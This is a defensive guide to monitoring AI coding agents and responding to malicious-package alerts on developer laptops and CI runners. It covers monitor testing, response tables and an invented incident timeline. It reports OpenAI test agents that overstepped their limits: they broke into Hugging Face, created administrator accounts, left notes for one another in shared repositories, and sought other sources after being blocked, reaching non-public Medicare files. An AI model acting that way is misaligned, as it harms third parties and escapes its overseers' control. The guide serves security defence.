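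The team should keep some attacks hidden from the people who tune the rules. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this when testing auto mode. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks, then retested on others that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Without the hidden set, Anthropic could not have known whether the classifier had improved in general or only on the attacks Apollo had shared.

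Small changes between test runs may be due to chance. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 attacks before an update and 16 afterwards, the team should examine the new misses but can't conclude that recall has fallen. A single failed test is enough to delay the update, however, if the monitor used to log every file an install script read and now logs none.

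## Responding to an alert on a laptop and on a build runner

The same malicious package calls for different responses on a laptop and on a build runner. After an alert, the laptop will normally still be on someone's desk, and an attacker may still be connected to it. The runner may be gone within minutes, while the secrets it held and the software it built remain in use elsewhere.

### What each response can prevent

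| Place | Response | Can it act before harm? | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Block the tool call | Yes, if a hook checks the call first | The agent retries, or the developer approves the call by hand |
| Laptop | Pause the agent | Only for actions the agent has not yet requested | A few minutes' delay |
| Laptop | Kill the agent's processes | Sometimes, but a program can steal a key in under a second | Lost work, or a half-finished change to a database |
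| Laptop | Isolate the machine | It can stop remote control and further uploads | The developer may lose hours waiting for an analyst |
| Runner | Refuse the connection | Yes, unless the data leaves through a permitted host | A failed build |
| Runner | Cancel the job | Yes, for later steps such as publishing | A repeated build, or a service left half updated |
| Runner | Revoke tokens | After the theft, but perhaps before the thief uses them | Other jobs and services that share the token fail |
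| Runner | Withdraw what the job built | Only for people who have not yet installed it | Customers' own builds may fail |

Pausing an agent does not pause the programs it has already started. A responder should pause the agent first, so that it cannot start replacements, and then kill its descendant processes.

Cancelling a job does not always stop it immediately, because a workflow can contain clean-up steps that run after a cancellation. Once the job ends, its GitHub token expires, but any cloud key or package-publishing token it held stays valid until someone revokes it.

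### Isolation and Elastic's runner procedure

The standard EDR response is to isolate the machine, which suits a laptop with a remote access trojan because it cuts the attacker off. Isolation also stops a coding agent whose model runs on a provider's servers, because the agent can no longer reach the model.

A short-lived runner may no longer exist by the time an analyst opens the alert, leaving no machine to isolate. Even if the job is still running, isolating the runner doesn't stop a thief from using an already stolen secret on another computer. Cutting a hosted runner off from GitHub would probably also end the job and destroy the evidence on the machine.

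Elastic's *Execution via GitHub Actions Runner* documents a detection rule and a response procedure for self-hosted runners. The rule fires when GitHub's Runner Worker process, or a shell running a runner's start-up script, launches any program on a long list. The list includes `ssh` and the network scanner `nmap`, but also `bash`, `node`, `cat` and `tar`. GitHub runs an ordinary script step by starting a shell, so almost any build could match. Elastic rates the alert medium severity and suggests excluding specific workflows if it fires too often.

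The advice on investigating an alert is sound for any runner. The analyst checks whether the command belongs to a known step, whether an authorised person started the run, and whether the machine made unexpected connections. But the response steps mostly suit a machine that stays on between jobs.

| Elastic's step | On a long-lived runner | On a single-job runner |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the machine | Stops an attacker from reaching other systems | The machine has probably gone |
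| Kill suspicious child processes | Ends malware that has outlived the job | The processes ended with the machine |
| Review its logs and configuration | May reveal what the attacker changed | Only records stored elsewhere remain |
| Restore it from a backup | Removes those changes | The next job gets a new machine, but someone should check the image it starts from |
| Permit only approved programs | Possible where builds vary little | The team has to build the restriction into the image |
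| Escalate to the security team | Useful | Useful, and more urgent |

None of the steps revokes a credential, cancels the job or checks what the job built, although the investigation advice repeatedly mentions credential theft. A team can keep the rule but needs to add all three actions, even for a long-lived runner.

The rule also runs only every five minutes. If a suspicious command starts one minute before the job ends, there is a one-in-five chance that the rule runs in that minute, even if the records arrive instantly. The rule searches the previous nine minutes, so it can still find the command after the runner is gone, but only if the sensor sent the record off the runner in time.

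### The order of work

The first task is to save the evidence outside the machine. For a runner, the evidence is the monitor's records, the workflow log, and the workflow file and lockfile from the commit being built. If the records already go to a central server, a responder can do this in a minute or two, and it should not delay the next step.

An incident in July 2026 shows the value of a complete log. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They then used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, so the stolen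 credentials in the log stayed within the company. A team that plans to use a model this way should choose and test one in advance.

Next, responders should revoke every credential the job could have read, including those with no recorded access. They should stop the workflow or block the malicious version before adding replacement credentials, because otherwise the next run may expose those too. On a laptop, they should isolate the machine before revoking credentials, because malware such as Miasma may react to a revoked token.

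Revoking individual tokens is not enough if an attacker can make new ones. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes how agents in a separate test found a signing key left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Responders also need to replace any exposed key that can issue credentials and look for accounts the attacker created. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made.

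The third task is to find every other job and laptop that ran the same version, since each one adds more credentials to revoke. Responders search by exact version and hash, and include packages installed as dependencies of others. For a GitHub action, they search by commit, because an attacker can move a tag, as happened in the tj-actions compromise. A job that never installed the package may still have restored a cache saved by one that did.

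The team should then check everything the affected jobs released, including packages, container images and caches. The Miasma packages showed that a valid build attestation does not prove that a release is safe. The team can rebuild the software on a clean runner from a reviewed commit and compare the result with the released version, although some builds differ harmlessly each time. Hugging Face checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. OpenAI found that an agent had replaced a trusted container image in an internal cache, but saw no evidence that any other job had used the replacement.

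The last step is to inspect the instructions and settings that remain after an agent's session ends. On a laptop, these include AGENTS.md, hooks, plugins, tool servers and start-up commands. A runner's copies disappear with the machine, but the job may have committed changes to the repository, opened a pull request or written to a shared service. In the OpenAI incident, agents left notes for one another on an internal package server, so deleting an agent's machine would not have removed its notes. Agents in later tests found the notes, and responders eventually disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

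### Who noticed, and how long it took

OpenAI had two warnings in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in a test, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the package server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

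The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, over a weekend. Hugging Face detected it and told the public on 16 July, without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its network. On 20 July, OpenAI staff investigating the activity found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, which helped the companies establish that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

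In its statement that day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. According to the later technical report, the 19 July alert at first showed no connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore didn't identify its own agents as the cause until a week after the attack ended, when Hugging Face had already been containing the damage for days.

The second incident took far longer to discover. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending during internal training and evaluation gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the access only when it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack.

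Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct much of what followed. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, reported the matter on 15 September to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

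| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 days |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to someone noticing it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From then to confirmation of the flaw and the report to the Directorate | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
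| From then to the Prime Minister's office | 15 to 19 September | About 4 days |

The email went to a public tip address that staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed it.

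OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. Its email said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but a later company statement, published in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among what the model retrieved. An organisation that receives such a notice should replace every credential the intruder could have reached, without waiting for the sender to finish investigating.

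OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then, the company had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

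Both incidents involved experimental models running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent will break into something. They are better evidence of how responses get delayed. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source, but the test continued because of a human decision.

### Automatic blocking and human review

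A team can decide whether to act automatically by comparing two costs. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, C the cost of acting on a false alarm, and H the harm that acting now would prevent. Acting is worthwhile when:

pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H)

Suppose wrongly cancelling a test job wastes 15 minutes of work, and stopping a real theft saves 50 hours of investigation and repair. Cancelling is worthwhile if more than about 0.5% of such alerts are real. If wrongly withdrawing a release wastes 100 hours of customers' time and withdrawing a malicious one saves 400, the threshold is 20%. A person should normally look at the evidence before withdrawing the release, while software can cancel the test job.

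Only 0.18% of the package detector's alerts in the earlier illustration were real, so one of its alerts would not justify even the cancellation. An alert from a rule that detects a search of the Runner Worker's memory would probably justify it.

H includes only the harm that a response can still prevent. Once a key has left the runner, cancelling the job may achieve little, but revoking the key may still prevent most of the damage. The estimates will be rough. C tends to grow each time a response is repeated, because developers whose builds keep failing may move their work to unmonitored jobs.

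Stopping a deployment halfway through can do more damage than letting it finish. A release workflow is safer with a check just before the publishing step that holds the release if an alert is unresolved. Blocking a single connection is also less disruptive than cancelling the whole job, although a build that depends on the connection will still fail.

Human review is slower, and it gets worse when people have too much to approve, as happened in Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. A team should therefore ask for approval only when a decision depends on information the monitor doesn't have, such as whether a developer asked for an upload. The request should show the action, its destination and the instruction that seems to have led to it.

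A reviewer also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The teams it pages are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour-long response is far too slow to stop a program from stealing a key, but such a rule might have stopped the activity of 27 June that day. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is the company's own reconstruction, and an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

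Blocking one action may also send an agent to another target. OpenAI's agent tried to get non-public data from a different Australian health agency before it reached the Medicare portal. The first agency's controls stopped it, but the agent still had a question to answer and kept looking for a source.

A monitor should therefore count refused actions across the whole session, as Claude Code does. If several seem to have the same aim, it should pause the agent and ask a person to change the task or end it. A network rule is harder to avoid than a rule against `curl`, because it can block the same upload when a script makes it.

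### A suspicious install, minute by minute

In this invented example, a coding agent has added version 2.4.1 of the `date-helper` package to `shop-app`, and its pull request starts a test job on a hosted runner. The runner holds a cloud key for a test system and a token for the company's package registry. The monitor blocks unfamiliar hosts and sends its records to a central server while the job runs.

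| Time | Event or action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:40 | `npm ci` installs `date-helper`, whose install script starts | The events still look ordinary |
| 14:00:42 | The script reads the cloud key and the registry token | Two kinds of credential set off an alert |
| 14:00:43 | The script tries to contact `files.example.net`, and the monitor refuses the connection | No earlier run has used this host |
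| 14:00:44 | The script sends a few kilobytes to GitHub | The job has to allow GitHub, so the secrets may have left |
| 14:00:50 | The monitor cancels the job and pages the on-call analyst | A wrong cancellation would cost only a repeated build |
| 14:02 | GitHub destroys the runner | There is no longer a machine to isolate |
| 14:06 | The analyst saves the records, workflow log and lockfile | They are now the only evidence of what happened |
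| 14:08 | The analyst blocks version 2.4.1 at the internal registry and pauses workflows that use it | Replacement secrets would otherwise be at risk |
| 14:10 | The analyst revokes both credentials and opens their audit logs | The cloud log shows one use from an unfamiliar address at 14:05 |
| 14:20 | A search finds the same version on one laptop and in a release job that ran at 11:30 | Neither the laptop nor the release job had a monitor that could block |
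| 14:22 | The analyst isolates the laptop, then revokes its credentials and those of the release job | The laptop may still be running the malware |
| 14:30 | The team withdraws the 11:30 release and warns customers | The warning says what is still unknown |
| 15:30 | A clean runner rebuilds the release without `date-helper` | The team compares the new files with the withdrawn ones |
| 16:00 | A reviewer traces the package name to a line in AGENTS.md and removes the line | The next agent session would have read the same instruction |

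The thief could use the test system's key for a little over nine minutes, and used it once. The release job's credentials were exposed for almost three hours, and customers could install the job's output for about as long. The quick response to the 14:00 alert did not shorten the first two and a half hours of that exposure, because nobody had received an alert about the release job.
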